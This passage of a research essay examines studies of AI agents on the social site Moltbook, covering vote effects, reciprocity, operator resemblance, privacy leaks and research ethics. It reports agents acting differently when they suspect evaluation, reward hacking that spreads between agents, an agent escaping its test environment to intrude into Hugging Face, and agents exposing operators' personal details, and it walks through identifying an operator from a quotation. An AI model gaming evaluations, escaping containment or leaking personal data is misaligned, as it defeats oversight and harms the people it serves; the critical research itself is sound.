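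Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which is another argument for field research. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. Its article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Laboratory researchers can often read a model's written reasoning, which field researchers almost never see, but this advantage may be shrinking too. The technical report behind the article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

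A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and Anthropic's audits suggest that it often does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model's internal state connected the belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for not saying in which direction those choices changed, or by how much.

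In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment with a tempting shortcut and tested whether they cheated less when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without that line and in 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

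Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct objective or an incorrect one moved success rates substantially, in opposite directions. So a model's behaviour may depend more on what it infers about the purpose of a situation than on whether it detects a test.

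If tests can mislead in either direction, researchers need data from real use to find out which way. But OpenAI could make its comparison because it sees how people use its models in private, while outside researchers mostly see public posts. An agent on Moltbook is writing for an audience on a site built for AI agents, and the model may adjust its posts to suit that setting, so they are weak evidence of how the same agent handles its operator's email.

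### Do upvotes change what agents do?

Two teams used overlapping data from early 2026 and came to opposite conclusions about whether agents respond to upvotes. Feng and colleagues concluded that agents respond strongly. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found no sign of a response. (Neither of these Lis is the author of the timing test.)

Feng and colleagues calculated the share of each agent's posts that it published after its highest-scoring post. They took a share above 50% to mean that the high score had made the agent more active. They then ranked the agents by karma, Moltbook's running total of approval. In the upper half of the ranking, the average share rose from about 35% among the less popular agents to about 60% among the most popular.

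The team did not work out what the ratio would be if upvotes had no effect. If each of an agent's n posts is equally likely to be its best, the number of posts after the best one ranges from 0 to n − 1 and averages (n − 1)/2, so the expected ratio is (n − 1)/(2n). MoltNet agents averaged seven posts, which gives an expected ratio of 43%. The figure is 33% for an agent with three posts and 49.5% for one with a hundred. The ratio expected by chance is therefore always below 50% and rises with the number of posts.

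Much of the reported trend could come from differences in how much agents post. Agents that post more have more chances to earn karma, so the popular agents are probably also the prolific ones, and their expected ratio is higher even if they ignore votes. The 35% in the middle of the ranking is about what we would expect by chance for an agent with three or four posts, and the median in Ayan's data was three.

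The 60% at the top does need another explanation, because chance can't push the average above 50%. But the ratio is high whenever an agent's best post comes early, and there are several uninteresting reasons why it might:

- Older posts had longer to collect votes, and those from the first days had fewer competitors.
- If the calculation picks the earliest of several tied posts, an agent whose posts all have the same score will seem to have peaked with its first.
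- An agent that wrote a popular essay in January and then published token messages all day on 9 February would have a ratio close to 1.

Operators' behaviour could also explain the result. Someone whose agent has just had a success has a good reason to leave it running, so the upvotes may have influenced the operator rather than the agent.

Feng and colleagues also report that success changes what agents write about. They compared each agent's posts with its description of itself using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Among 9,214 agents, the average similarity fell from 0.345 before the best post to 0.256 after it. However, the team also found that similarity generally declines over agents' first week, so dividing an agent's history at a random post might show a fall too. Switching to token messages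 would also lower the similarity, since a line of machine-readable code doesn't resemble an agent's description of itself. Elsewhere in the paper, the team compared real pairs of descriptions and posts with shuffled pairs, and a similar check here would show how much of the fall is related to votes.

Li and colleagues built such a check into their measure. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive windows of, for example, ten posts. In each window they took the top-scoring 30% and the bottom-scoring 30% and calculated the average embedding of each group. They then measured how far the agent's next window was from each group, compared with the current window, and combined the two changes:

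Net Progress = change in distance from the bottom group − change in distance from the top group

If the next window is 0.05 closer to the top group and 0.02 further from the bottom group, Net Progress is 0.07. A positive value means the agent is moving towards the kind of post that earned votes.

Li and colleagues built a permutation baseline by shuffling the scores among the posts in each window and recalculating Net Progress. Shuffling keeps the texts and their order but removes the connection between posts and votes. Anything else that makes an agent's writing drift, such as a new topic on the site, affects the real and shuffled values alike. The real values centred on zero and almost coincided with the shuffled ones. The team got the same result when it compared wording instead of meaning.

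The team also tested whether agents pick up ideas from posts they comment on. For each comment, it measured how similar the agent's previous 20 posts and next 20 posts were to the post that received the comment. The change in similarity was about zero, no different from the change for a random post published the same day.

These tests could miss a real effect. An agent needed at least 20 posts to fill two windows of ten, and the average author in the data had 7.5, so the result describes only the busiest agents. The data end on 8 February, so agents had at most twelve days to adapt. If most posts in a window have nearly the same score, the division into top and bottom groups is nearly arbitrary. A small average difference can also be hard to detect when two distributions overlap.

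Even so, Li and colleagues' result is more convincing, because their baseline shows what the data would look like if votes did nothing. Both conclusions could be true, since agents could post more after a success without changing what they write about. But Feng and colleagues' ratio doesn't show that agents post more. A convincing test would probably require upvoting posts at random, which means intervening on the site.

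### Why reciprocity figures differ

Estimates of reciprocity, or how often agents return each other's attention, also differ. Published rates for Moltbook include 1.09% and 4.1%, and Feng and colleagues report 2.9%. All three could describe the same behaviour.

The reciprocity rate depends first on whether the researcher counts pairs or links. Suppose 100 pairs of agents have been in contact, and in three of them each agent has commented on the other. Counted by pairs, reciprocity is 3%. Counted by links, with one link for each direction of contact, it is 5.8%, because six of the 103 links are returned. Feng and colleagues describe their rate as mutual commenting between pairs.

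Missing comments lower the measured rate further, because a crawl has to record both directions of an exchange. If it records each link with probability q, the measured link-based rate is q times the true rate. A true link-based rate of 4.1% would appear as 1.09% in a study that counted pairs and missed a little under half of the links. This may not be why the two published figures differ, but gaps in coverage of this size are common. MoltNet holds 3.2 million comments for the whole month, while Ayan counted 4.4 million on 5 February alone.

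Spam also affects measured reciprocity, because an account that comments on 10,000 posts and never gets an answer can add thousands of one-way links. The length of the study matters too, since agents need time to answer. All the figures show that agents rarely respond to each other, but a difference between two studies isn't enough to conclude that reciprocity on Moltbook rose or fell.

### Similar curves, different causes

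De Marzo and colleagues made the most extensive comparison with human communities, comparing Moltbook's first eight months with published findings on Reddit and Twitter. On all three sites, most posts attract little attention and a few attract an enormous amount. Researchers often describe this pattern with a power law, in which the frequency of posts falls as a fixed power of the attention they receive. If the exponent is 2, posts with ten times as many comments are a hundred times rarer.

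| Quantity | Exponent on Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post | 2.22 | 1.7 to 1.9 (Reddit) |
| Subscribers per community | 2.40 | about 1.86 (Reddit) |
| Growth of direct replies with size of discussion | 1.03 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| Growth of upvotes with size of discussion | 0.79 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| Depth of discussion against width | −0.97 | about −1 (Reddit and Twitter) |
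| Decline in new comments as a post ages | −1.23 | about −1 (Twitter) |

Moltbook differs most clearly from Reddit in upvotes. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, while on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether downvotes, the author's standing, votes that stop arriving before comments do, or contentious subjects explained the difference, and none did.

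A study of Moltbook suggests that its similarities to human platforms reflect universal mechanisms of attention that do not depend on whether the users are people or agents. But very different processes can produce the same curve. One example from the study is the relationship between a discussion's depth (its longest chain of replies) and its width (the largest number of comments at any one level). On human platforms, discussions that are deep for their size tend to be narrow, and Moltbook shows almost exactly the same relationship. One process that produces this relationship is branching, where replies prompt more replies and both depth and width grow with the square root of the number of comments.

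Discussions on Moltbook have a median depth of three and barely deepen as they grow, because most agents reply directly to the original post. Depth and width still appear inversely related because De Marzo and colleagues divide both by the square root of the number of comments. If depth stays constant and width grows in proportion to the number of comments, scaled depth falls exactly as fast as scaled width rises. They checked for this and ruled out branching. Someone who saw only the matching exponents could easily have concluded that agents hold conversations the way people do.

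The wiki study gives a second example. A few wiki pages attracted many of the agents. The usual explanation is preferential attachment, in which things attract attention because they are already popular. De Marzo and colleagues could separate popularity from visibility because the wiki's list of recent changes showed only the latest edits. Among pages with similar numbers of previous authors, a page that appeared ten times in the last 100 edits was about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as one that appeared once. Among equally visible pages, having a few previous authors roughly doubled the chance, but more authors, up to fifty, made no further difference.

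The team then simulated agents that create a new page 26% of the time and otherwise pick a random line from the last 100 edits. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki. Although no simulated agent preferred popular pages, each edit put a page back at the top of the list, where the next agent was likely to find it.

The Moltbook paper attributes the patterns it reports partly to agents connecting preferentially to popular content, and cites the wiki study as support. But the wiki study found that recent activity drew agents to a page, while accumulated popularity had little effect.

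The wiki study's explanation, that agents copy whatever they see in proportion to how often they see it, is also questionable for the choice of page. Agents looking for the page about their own task would produce a similar pattern, because when many agents are working on a task, its page takes up more of the recent edits and more of the next arrivals are looking for it. A simulation without tasks can't distinguish this from copying. The evidence from wording is stronger. Some agents called the fourth round of a task "R4" and others called it "#4", a choice unrelated to which task they were doing. Agents that saw only "#4" on a page wrote "R4" just 5% of the time.

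Feng and colleagues report that 13.7% of comments are hostile when the original post is hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise. They call this contagion, and it may be, but a divisive subject would also make both the post and the comments more hostile, even if neither affected the other.

### Would the findings hold for other agents?

De Marzo and colleagues call the weak growth of upvotes a stable signature of AI agents. It is certainly stable on Moltbook, where the exponent stayed between 0.755 and 0.873 in every part of the data they examined. But an agent has to send a separate request to cast a vote, and Moltbook's instruction files influence whether it does. Data from a single platform can't show how much of the pattern comes from the agents and how much from the site.

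A larger sample from the same platform doesn't ensure external validity, the degree to which a finding holds for other agents, platforms and periods. Data on 185,000 agents allow very precise statements about Moltbook, but they are closer to a single observation about agents on social platforms in general, because nearly all of these agents use OpenClaw and follow the same instructions for using the site. Another agent-only network, Chirper.ai, has about 65,000 agents, but its designers chose the models in advance.

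Results can differ greatly between settings. Agents on the wiki copied one another heavily, while Li and colleagues found that Moltbook agents were unaffected by the posts they commented on. Both findings could be right, because the studies measured influence over different periods. The wiki study measured what an agent wrote while looking at a page, and names that had scrolled out of the recent edits had little influence. Li and colleagues measured an agent's next 20 posts, most of them written long after the comment. Agents may copy what is in front of them and then return to their usual habits. The wiki agents also had a practical reason to read one another's notes, which could help them pass a test.

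Researchers usually do not know which models they are studying, and operators can switch models at any time. Behaviour can also change considerably from one version to the next. In peralice's experiment, one line about a benchmark lowered cheating by 4 percentage points in Fable 5.1 and by 27 in Fable 5.2. A finding from February 2026 describes whatever mixture of models operators were using then, and researchers cannot reconstruct that mixture from the posts.

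The operators are a self-selected group. In the first weeks, they were people willing to install new and risky software and let it post in public. Many studies narrow the group further. For example, Feng and colleagues could compare personas with posts for only 22.2% of the agents in MoltNet because the rest lacked a long enough description, and operators who write a long description may well differ from those who write nothing.

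Most agents disappear quickly, so a study of long-term change can only follow the survivors. If operators tend to shut down agents that nobody responds to, the survivors will seem to have done well because of the attention they received, even if no agent ever changed its behaviour.

Some patterns from the launch did not last. During the first weeks, comments per post followed a clean power law. Over eight months, the better fit is a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually falls off faster. The distribution of discussion depth had one peak at launch and later had two. Other findings have held up. De Marzo and colleagues measured how attention to a post fades for posts created on the 15th of each month from February to August, and the seven curves nearly coincide. Repeating an analysis month by month is an easy way to check whether a result depends on the launch, but most of the studies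 from February could not do it.

The period a study covers can change even its basic statistics. In Li and colleagues' data, which end on 8 February, 81% of posts received a comment. In MoltNet, which continues to the end of the month, only 34.4% did. The lower figure may reflect the 356,389 token messages posted on 9 February rather than a decline in conversation. If none of those messages received a comment, 80% of MoltNet's other posts did, almost the same as in the earlier data.

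Platform resets cause similar trouble, and the dates of the February shutdown are still uncertain. Li and colleagues count 163,976 interactions on 2 February, when the site was offline according to the timing study, and list nothing for 1 February. The shutdown probably began on 31 January and ended at 13:25 UTC on 2 February, a day earlier than reported in the timing study. It would then have lasted just under 44 hours, which would explain the missing day. Any comparison of behaviour before and after the shutdown should therefore use the earlier date.

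### Designs that give researchers more control

Researchers who set up the agents themselves can avoid many of these problems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the hypotheses and planned analyses before the data came in. This prevents a researcher from choosing a cut-off afterwards because it gives an interesting result.

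Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On Moltbook, a difference like that could have several explanations, because agents that interact may share an operator, a set of instructions or an interest in the same token. An experimenter can rule these out by deciding which agents see a cheat.

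The drawback is that the agents are in a test again. If they suspect this, they may cheat more or less often than in real use, though a comparison between two groups is safer if both are equally suspicious. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, an agent that saw a cheat accepted may have inferred that the exercise rewarded cheating, instead of following its teammate. But rejected cheats also spread, which is evidence against this explanation, because agents should have learned from a rejection that cheating was not allowed.

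*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) falls between an experiment and a field study. The researchers ran their own OpenClaw agents in a live environment, where the agents had lasting memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and could edit files and run commands. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, some making ordinary requests and others trying to provoke failures. The team wrote up eleven cases. The agents used the same software as most of those on Moltbook, but the team knew who had set up each one and could compare what people had asked for with what the agent did. In the MJ Rathbun case, outsiders had to rely on the operator's account of what the agent had been asked to do.

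The twenty AI researchers in the study were not typical users, and some of them deliberately caused trouble. The eleven cases show that certain failures can happen with ordinary software and realistic access, but not how often they happen to other people. The agents also did not spend months among thousands of strangers' agents, so the study provides little evidence about spam, fashions or the slow decline of a community.

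Li's timing categories lack error rates, which researchers could also measure using agents with known operators. They could do this on a private site like Moltbook, with people who had agreed to take part, before anyone applied the categories to strangers.

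## What agents reveal about the people who run them

A study of agents becomes a study of people when the agents' posts contain facts about their operators, or when the researcher compares those posts with the operators' own writing. Luo and colleagues asked whether Moltbook agents resemble the particular people who run them, and whether the agents reveal personal information. Their results matter even to researchers with no interest in operators, because those researchers are collecting the same posts.

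### Matching agents to X accounts

Luo and colleagues began with the 17,745 agents that had posted and had a linked X account. They downloaded up to ten of each operator's most recent posts on X, excluding replies and reposts, and removed the standard messages that operators post to claim an agent. They then dropped operators with no posts left and 91 agents that had written only titles. This left 10,659 pairs of agents and operators, most with little text. The median agent had two posts and the median operator had eight.

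The team measured 43 features of the operators' and agents' writing and calculated a rank correlation for each one. For example, they ranked the operators by how often they mentioned cryptocurrency, ranked the agents the same way, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Group | Features | Significantly correlated | Median correlation | Strongest significant correlation |
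|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 6 | 5 | 0.101 | cryptocurrency (0.166) |
| Values | 7 | 6 | 0.043 | political leaning, scored by a language model (0.061) |
| Emotion | 12 | 10 | 0.064 | negative wording (0.153) |
| Style | 18 | 16 | 0.077 | share of capital letters (0.174) |

The correlations disappeared when the team paired agents with random operators, so they don't just reflect a general interest in AI and cryptocurrency on the site. But they are small. The median across all 43 features, 0.067, corresponds to less than half a percent of the variation in ranks, and the strongest corresponds to about 3%. These measures are too weak to identify an individual operator, and if agents expose their operators, they do so mostly through what they say.

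Shared language may explain some of the resemblance. The word lists are in English, and for most features the team first deleted all non-ASCII characters, which removes Chinese or Japanese text entirely. An operator and an agent who both write in Chinese would both score near zero on topics, pronouns and emotions, while an English-speaking pair would not. That would produce positive correlations on many features even if the agent shared only a language with its operator. Some agents do write in Chinese, since one of the ten most discussed posts in Mukherjee and colleagues' data has a Chinese title.

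Luo and colleagues describe no control for language. In one test, however, they shuffled agents only among pairs that mentioned the same topics, and 28 of 30 correlations survived. This restriction probably removes part of the language effect, because pairs with no English keywords would tend to end up in the same group. Repeating the analysis with only English-speaking pairs would be a better test.

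### Did the agents learn it, or did someone write it?

Luo and colleagues think the resemblance builds up as people use their agents. Their main evidence against deliberate configuration comes from about 5,300 agents without a public bio. Among these, 33 of the 37 significant correlations remained, and the median was slightly higher, at 0.074. But the agent writes its own bio during registration, based on settings that outsiders can't see. An agent without a bio may still have a long persona file, and the operator could easily have put their own interests into it.

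The team also found that pairs alike in one group of features tended to be alike in the others, with an average correlation of 0.092. This is evidence against operators configuring topics, tone and values separately. However, a single instruction to "write like me" would have the same effect, and Luo and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a broad instruction like this.

If operators wrote the posts themselves, the resemblance would be trivial. The team first checked whether posting continued around the clock, and across the whole sample it did. This is weak evidence about individual accounts, because operators live in different time zones, and midnight to 8 a.m. on the US east coast is daytime in much of Asia.

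The team then used two filters to remove accounts that looked human-run. One used four signs, such as long silences and little overnight posting, and removed 942 agents, leaving 36 of the 37 correlations significant. The other used Li's cut-off, a CoV above 1.0, and removed 2,142 agents, leaving 32 correlations significant.

Both filters require at least three posts per agent, so they couldn't classify 6,462 of the 10,659 agents, and these stayed in the sample. The second filter flagged just over half of the 4,197 agents it could classify. The results barely changed after filtering, but three quarters of the 8,517 agents left after the second filter had never been checked.

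As a last check, the team split the sample at the median of each of 18 measures related to automation. In every half, between 26 and 36 features remained significantly correlated. The lowest count, 26, was for the half that posted most regularly, which Li would consider the most automated. The other half had 32. We would expect this difference if human-written posts contributed to the resemblance, but it could be chance, and regular timing is weak evidence of autonomy anyway.

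Luo and colleagues also give a benchmark that makes human authorship harder to dismiss. They say that one person's style on two platforms correlates at about 0.10 to 0.15. If operators wrote everything for half the accounts, and the other half wrote nothing like their operators, the overall correlation would be roughly 0.05 to 0.075. That is about what the team found, and it could arise without any agent having learned from its operator. The paper they cite for the benchmark is about how speakers in a dialogue adapt to each other, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

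### Were the operators' posts older than the agents?

Luo and colleagues say in their introduction that the operators' X posts all predate the agents, which would mean the agents could not have influenced the operators. But according to their data section, they collected the most recent posts as of 7 February, five days after collecting the agents' posts, and did not exclude posts written after each agent was created. The data section describes the actual collection, so the claim in the introduction must be wrong. The agents could therefore have influenced the posts, since someone who has just set up an agent may post about AI more than usual, quote the agent, or even have it write for their X account.

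None of the robustness checks filters the posts by date, and one of them probably makes the problem worse. To reduce noise, the team repeated the analysis for the 2,258 operators who had a full ten posts. But the team had fetched at most ten posts per person before removing the claim messages, so the filter had removed none of these operators' posts. Unless the filter missed the claim message or the operator had deleted it, all ten posts were written after the operator claimed the agent.

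In this group, the correlation for AI as a topic rises from 0.101 to 0.170, and for cryptocurrency from 0.166 to 0.219. Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to better measurement. That may be right, but the correlations would also rise if people were posting about their new agents. An agent is unlikely to have changed its operator's use of capital letters within a week, so the problem mainly affects topics. The team could fix it by dropping every post newer than the agent.

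### What the agents disclosed

By a measure that doesn't depend on the X posts, 3,685 agents (34.6%) disclosed personal information about their operator at least once. The team used Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to check each of the 44,588 agent posts separately for such information. They instructed it to ignore what agents said about themselves and to answer no when uncertain. They kept only high-confidence judgements and removed any category of information that already appeared in the agent's bio.

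| Information about the operator | Agents | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2,906 | 27.3% |
| Location | 1,288 | 12.1% |
| Family and relationships | 645 | 6.1% |
| Routines and habits | 487 | 4.6% |
| Finances | 428 | 4.0% |
| Health | 105 | 1.0% |

Most of these agents disclosed something about work, which can be as harmless as mentioning that they help their operator write software. At most 5% revealed anything about health or finances, but that is still several hundred people in less than a week.

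Two authors checked samples of the judgements by hand. They rejected 12.0% of the high-confidence disclosures and 41.1% of the medium-confidence ones, and found six missed disclosures among 361 posts that the model had judged to contain none. Applying these rates to all posts suggests about 18% contained a disclosure, compared with the reported 14.0%, because the reported figure excludes about 2,000 genuine disclosures in the medium-confidence group. The share of agents with a disclosure grows with activity, reaching 47.9% among those with five or more posts. Over a longer period, the overall share would probably be well above 34.6%.

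However, nobody asked the operators whether the statements were true. A language model writing about "my human" can invent a job or an illness. An invented illness can still harm the operator if the agent that posts it is linked to their real account.

It is also unclear how many disclosures were unintended. Luo and colleagues note that 47.4% of the disclosing posts were negative or mocking, which they think operators would be unlikely to request. But the classifier labelled only 1.2% of the posts neutral, although three quarters of them were about work, so it seems to recognise neutral text poorly. The team also describes three operators whose agents wrote about serious personal difficulties that the operators had never mentioned on X. These cases are stronger evidence of unintended disclosure, but one of the agents was also asking for money, which its operator may have told it to do.

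Agents may also disclose more because others do. *Got a Secret?* (2026), an evaluation of privacy among interacting agents, describes a thread that opened with a neutral prompt. In early replies, agents volunteered names, ages, employers and health information, and later ones added family details that nobody had requested. If this is common, an operator can't judge the risk just by testing an agent in private.

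Finally, Luo and colleagues examined whether disclosure was related to resemblance, combining the 43 features into one similarity score for each pair. A one-standard-deviation increase in this score was associated with a 1.32-percentage-point higher chance of disclosure, which would take an average agent from 34.6% to about 36%. The analysis controlled for factors including the number and length of an agent's posts.

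When the team removed the agents with irregular timing, the increase was almost the same with these controls, at 1.28 points. Without the controls, it was only 0.61 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.227). One of the controls is how often an agent refers to its owner, which is difficult to avoid when disclosing something about them. Controlling for something so close to the outcome makes the remaining association hard to interpret. The largest increase, 3.40 points, comes from the operators with ten posts, who probably wrote all of them after claiming their agents.

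The 1.32-point result is too fragile to support the team's proposal for extra screening of agents that closely resemble their operators. Screening every post for personal information would be more direct. The team also suggests letting operators mark information as private, so that the agent can use it for tasks but not publish it, and regularly showing operators a sample of what their agents have posted. Neither of these suggestions depends on the result.

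Uncertainty about whether operators or agents wrote the posts matters much less for privacy than for claims about agents' behaviour. Researchers are studying either operators' own words or information that agents posted about people who may not know it is public.

### From a quotation to a name

Suppose a paper quotes an agent as writing, "My human restores church organs and has been too ill to work since March." The example is invented, and the paper has removed the agent's name. A curious reader could still identify the operator in three steps:

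1. The reader searches for the sentence in a public copy of the site. Ayan, for example, released a full dataset of posts and comments on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. The search returns the post and the name of the agent.
2. The reader looks up the agent's owner. Moltbook's homepage has itself displayed recent agents with their linked social accounts, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Research datasets contain the link too. Feng and colleagues' MoltNet has X account details for the owners of 52,344 agents.
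3. The reader opens the X account, which may show a real name, a photograph and an employer. If it doesn't, there are few enough organ restorers that the profession and a town might be sufficient.

The reader now knows that a named person has been seriously ill. Every source was public, but hardly anyone would have made the connection if the paper hadn't singled out that sentence among millions. Luo and colleagues took the same risk when they illustrated each category of disclosure with verbatim excerpts, removing usernames but leaving in distinctive details.

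Researchers can also link an agent to the wrong person. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, 2,328 of the 11,874 agents are linked to the X account of Moltbook's founder, and no other account is linked to more than four. They explain that the founder created many agents for maintenance and testing. But the same account is listed as the owner of all ten agents whose posts attracted the most discussion. A crawler that recorded the founder's account whenever it failed to find the real owner's would produce this pattern. Such an error would attribute an agent's disclosures to someone who had nothing to do with it.

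Some posts contain direct identifiers. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched for email addresses, phone numbers and cryptocurrency addresses, as well as passwords and access keys. To check their findings, they looked up the internet provider and region behind IP addresses, and counted cryptocurrency addresses as active if they had a recorded transaction. Researchers can do all this without contacting anyone, but each lookup adds to what they know about an operator.

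Analysis can also produce information that was never public. Luo and colleagues had Google's Gemini score the political leaning of every operator from at most ten posts. Among the 226 operators who also received a non-zero score from a method based on partisan phrases, the two methods agreed on left or right only 65.5% of the time. That level of agreement may be adequate for estimating a correlation across thousands of pairs, but publishing the scores with usernames would give many people the wrong political label.

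### Is public information free to use?

The usual defence of this research is that all the data were public. Operators connected their agents to a site where humans were explicitly welcome to observe, and announced the connection on X themselves. Journalists and casual visitors can read the same pages. If researchers needed permission for every post, they could hardly study spam, fraud or privacy leaks, since the people responsible would be the least likely to agree.

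In their ethics statement, Feng and colleagues say their data contain no personally identifiable information because humans only observe the site. In the next paragraph, they acknowledge that many agents are associated with people's X accounts, and say they did not analyse or report this information. But their dataset includes usernames and bios from those accounts, so the first statement is wrong.

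Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, is one reply to the argument from publicity. It holds that the norms of the setting where someone shared information still apply when others pass it on. Whether passing it on is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it, and on what terms. Patients tell doctors about their illnesses to get treatment, so a doctor who tells a patient's employer has violated that understanding, even if the neighbours already knew.

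An operator might tell an agent about an illness so that it can book appointments. When the agent mentions the illness on Moltbook, the sender, audience and purpose all change. They change again when a researcher quotes the post in a paper, and again if someone identifies the operator by name.

The argument from publicity is strongest when the person chose to publish the information. People who post on X have normally read what they posted. An agent's operator chose to release the agent but may never have seen what it disclosed about them, and they can't delete or object to a post they don't know about. Heartbeats run unattended, and an agent can post up to 48 times a day. MJ Rathbun's operator said they had not read the attack on Shambaugh before it appeared.

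Some operators may also have been unusually careful about privacy. Van Eeden (2026) notes in *Is Moltbook the Next Privacy Issue?* that OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, which attracted people who no longer trusted AI companies with sensitive data. Interviews could show how closely operators follow what their agents publish. The interview guide for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) includes questions for Moltbook operators about a post by their agent that stuck with them and what, if anything, they did about it.

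Contextual integrity is hard to apply to Moltbook because the site was less than a week old when Luo and colleagues collected its posts, so it had few established norms to violate. Some operators probably enjoyed having their agents gossip about them. Quoting a post about an illness in a way that lets readers find the person clearly violates contextual integrity. It is much less clear whether counting the posts that mention illness does. Counting seems defensible to me, especially since operators have good reason to want to know how often agents leak information. A study can report how often that happens without reproducing what leaked.

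### Which safeguards work?

Removing usernames is the easiest safeguard, but it is weak when the text remains searchable. Luo and colleagues found that 6.8% of agents' names directly reference the owner's X username, so deleting the username column would not remove every username. Other datasets can restore what one team leaves out. When Feng and colleagues merged their ten sources, they filled empty fields from whichever source had a value and preferred longer descriptions to shorter ones. This is sensible for data quality, but it means that an operator's details can end up in the merged dataset if even one source kept them.

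Paraphrasing a quotation defeats a search for the exact words. It protects less against a search by meaning, which anyone can run on a downloaded copy of the posts using embeddings. Distinctive facts also remain after rewording, so "a craftsman who repairs organs" is no harder to find than the original. Researchers should change or omit such facts, say that they have done so, and then check that they can't find the post from their own version, since a reader could try the same search.

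Aggregation protects people much better, and most of the findings about Moltbook need only aggregate figures. A table showing that 105 agents mentioned their operators' health identifies nobody. Small groups need more care. Luo and colleagues report a political correlation for just 29 pairs, and while that single number is harmless, publishing the 29 rows behind it would not be. Aggregation also offers no protection if researchers release the underlying data.

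Mukherjee and colleagues ask users of their dataset to aggregate results and not to identify individuals. But the dataset includes 9,019 linked X accounts, and their own tables print owners' usernames next to the agents' names. They redacted only the offensive usernames. Their request depends on the goodwill of everyone who downloads the files, and it is less convincing because they did not follow it themselves.

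Restricted release means publishing the code and summary data but giving the full text only to researchers who agree to conditions. This makes it harder for others to find mistakes, a serious drawback in a field where reanalysis has mattered so much. It also achieves little for posts that are already in several public archives, but it is still worthwhile for anything a team has added, such as links to X accounts, political scores or labels marking which posts reveal an illness. A file of those labels would save a malicious reader from searching through millions of posts.

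Restricted release would also make it easier to respect deletions. Mukherjee and colleagues keep posts that have been deleted from Moltbook and mark them as deleted, because deletions help them study moderation. But if an operator deletes a post because it reveals something about them, the dataset still reveals it. Researchers could discard the text and keep a record that the post was deleted and when, which would preserve much of the research value. They can't remove the text from copies that strangers have already downloaded.

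### Tracing an agent to its owner

People harmed by an agent, by contrast, may be unable to find out who runs it. Shambaugh learned about MJ Rathbun's operator only because the operator came forward. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites an intrusion into Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but nothing in the traffic showed whose agent it was. That became clear only when the two companies connected their investigations.

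Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents that use a model hosted by a company. An authorised body, such as a law-enforcement agency or a platform's abuse team, places distinctive text where the agent is expected to read it, for example an unusual reference code in a support message. When the agent reads it, its software sends the text to the model provider as part of a normal request. At the authorised body's request, the provider searches its logs from a narrow period for that text and identifies the account responsible. In the team's tests, detection was nearly perfect when operators were not trying to hide.

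The proposal protects privacy better than Moltbook's public links in one important respect. Moltbook publicly identifies each agent's owner, whether or not the agent has done anything wrong. Under the proposal, operators don't have to register in advance or reveal their identity continuously, and a search happens only after an incident. The provider would check that each request is authorised and has a legitimate basis, limit how many it accepts, and keep records for audit.

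The proposal depends on providers keeping logs of what agents send them, linked to customer accounts. For an OpenClaw agent, those logs can include the operator's preferences, memories and private conversations. Keeping logs longer would make more incidents traceable but would expose more people if the logs leaked. Under the proposal, the provider also keeps each request confidential from the operator. Secrecy may be necessary during an investigation, but if it never ends, a wrongly identified operator has no chance to object.

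Much also depends on who counts as an authorised body. Chocron and colleagues include infrastructure providers and other accountable organisations acting for the people affected, which could cover many companies. A court or an independent reviewer should probably approve any request to reveal a name. Providers could often stop the harm without revealing a name, by warning the operator or suspending the account.

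Researchers should not have this power just because they want to know who is behind an interesting agent. If they need to reach an operator, the platform or the model provider could forward a message and let the operator decide whether to reply.

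## Whether operators are research subjects and when their consent is needed

Most teams that study Moltbook have never contacted the agents' operators, and some say they didn't need to because their research involved no human subjects. In the United States, "human subject" is a legal term, and whether it covers an operator depends on what a researcher collects and how. A study can have human subjects even if the researcher contacts no one.

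### The legal definition and the exemption for public data

The definition is in the Common Rule, a regulation shared by US federal departments that covers research with people that those departments conduct, fund or regulate. Universities often go further. Duke University Health System (2026), for example, requires its ethics board to review all research on human subjects by its staff, whoever funds it. The rule usually doesn't cover a company or a hobbyist studying Moltbook without federal money.

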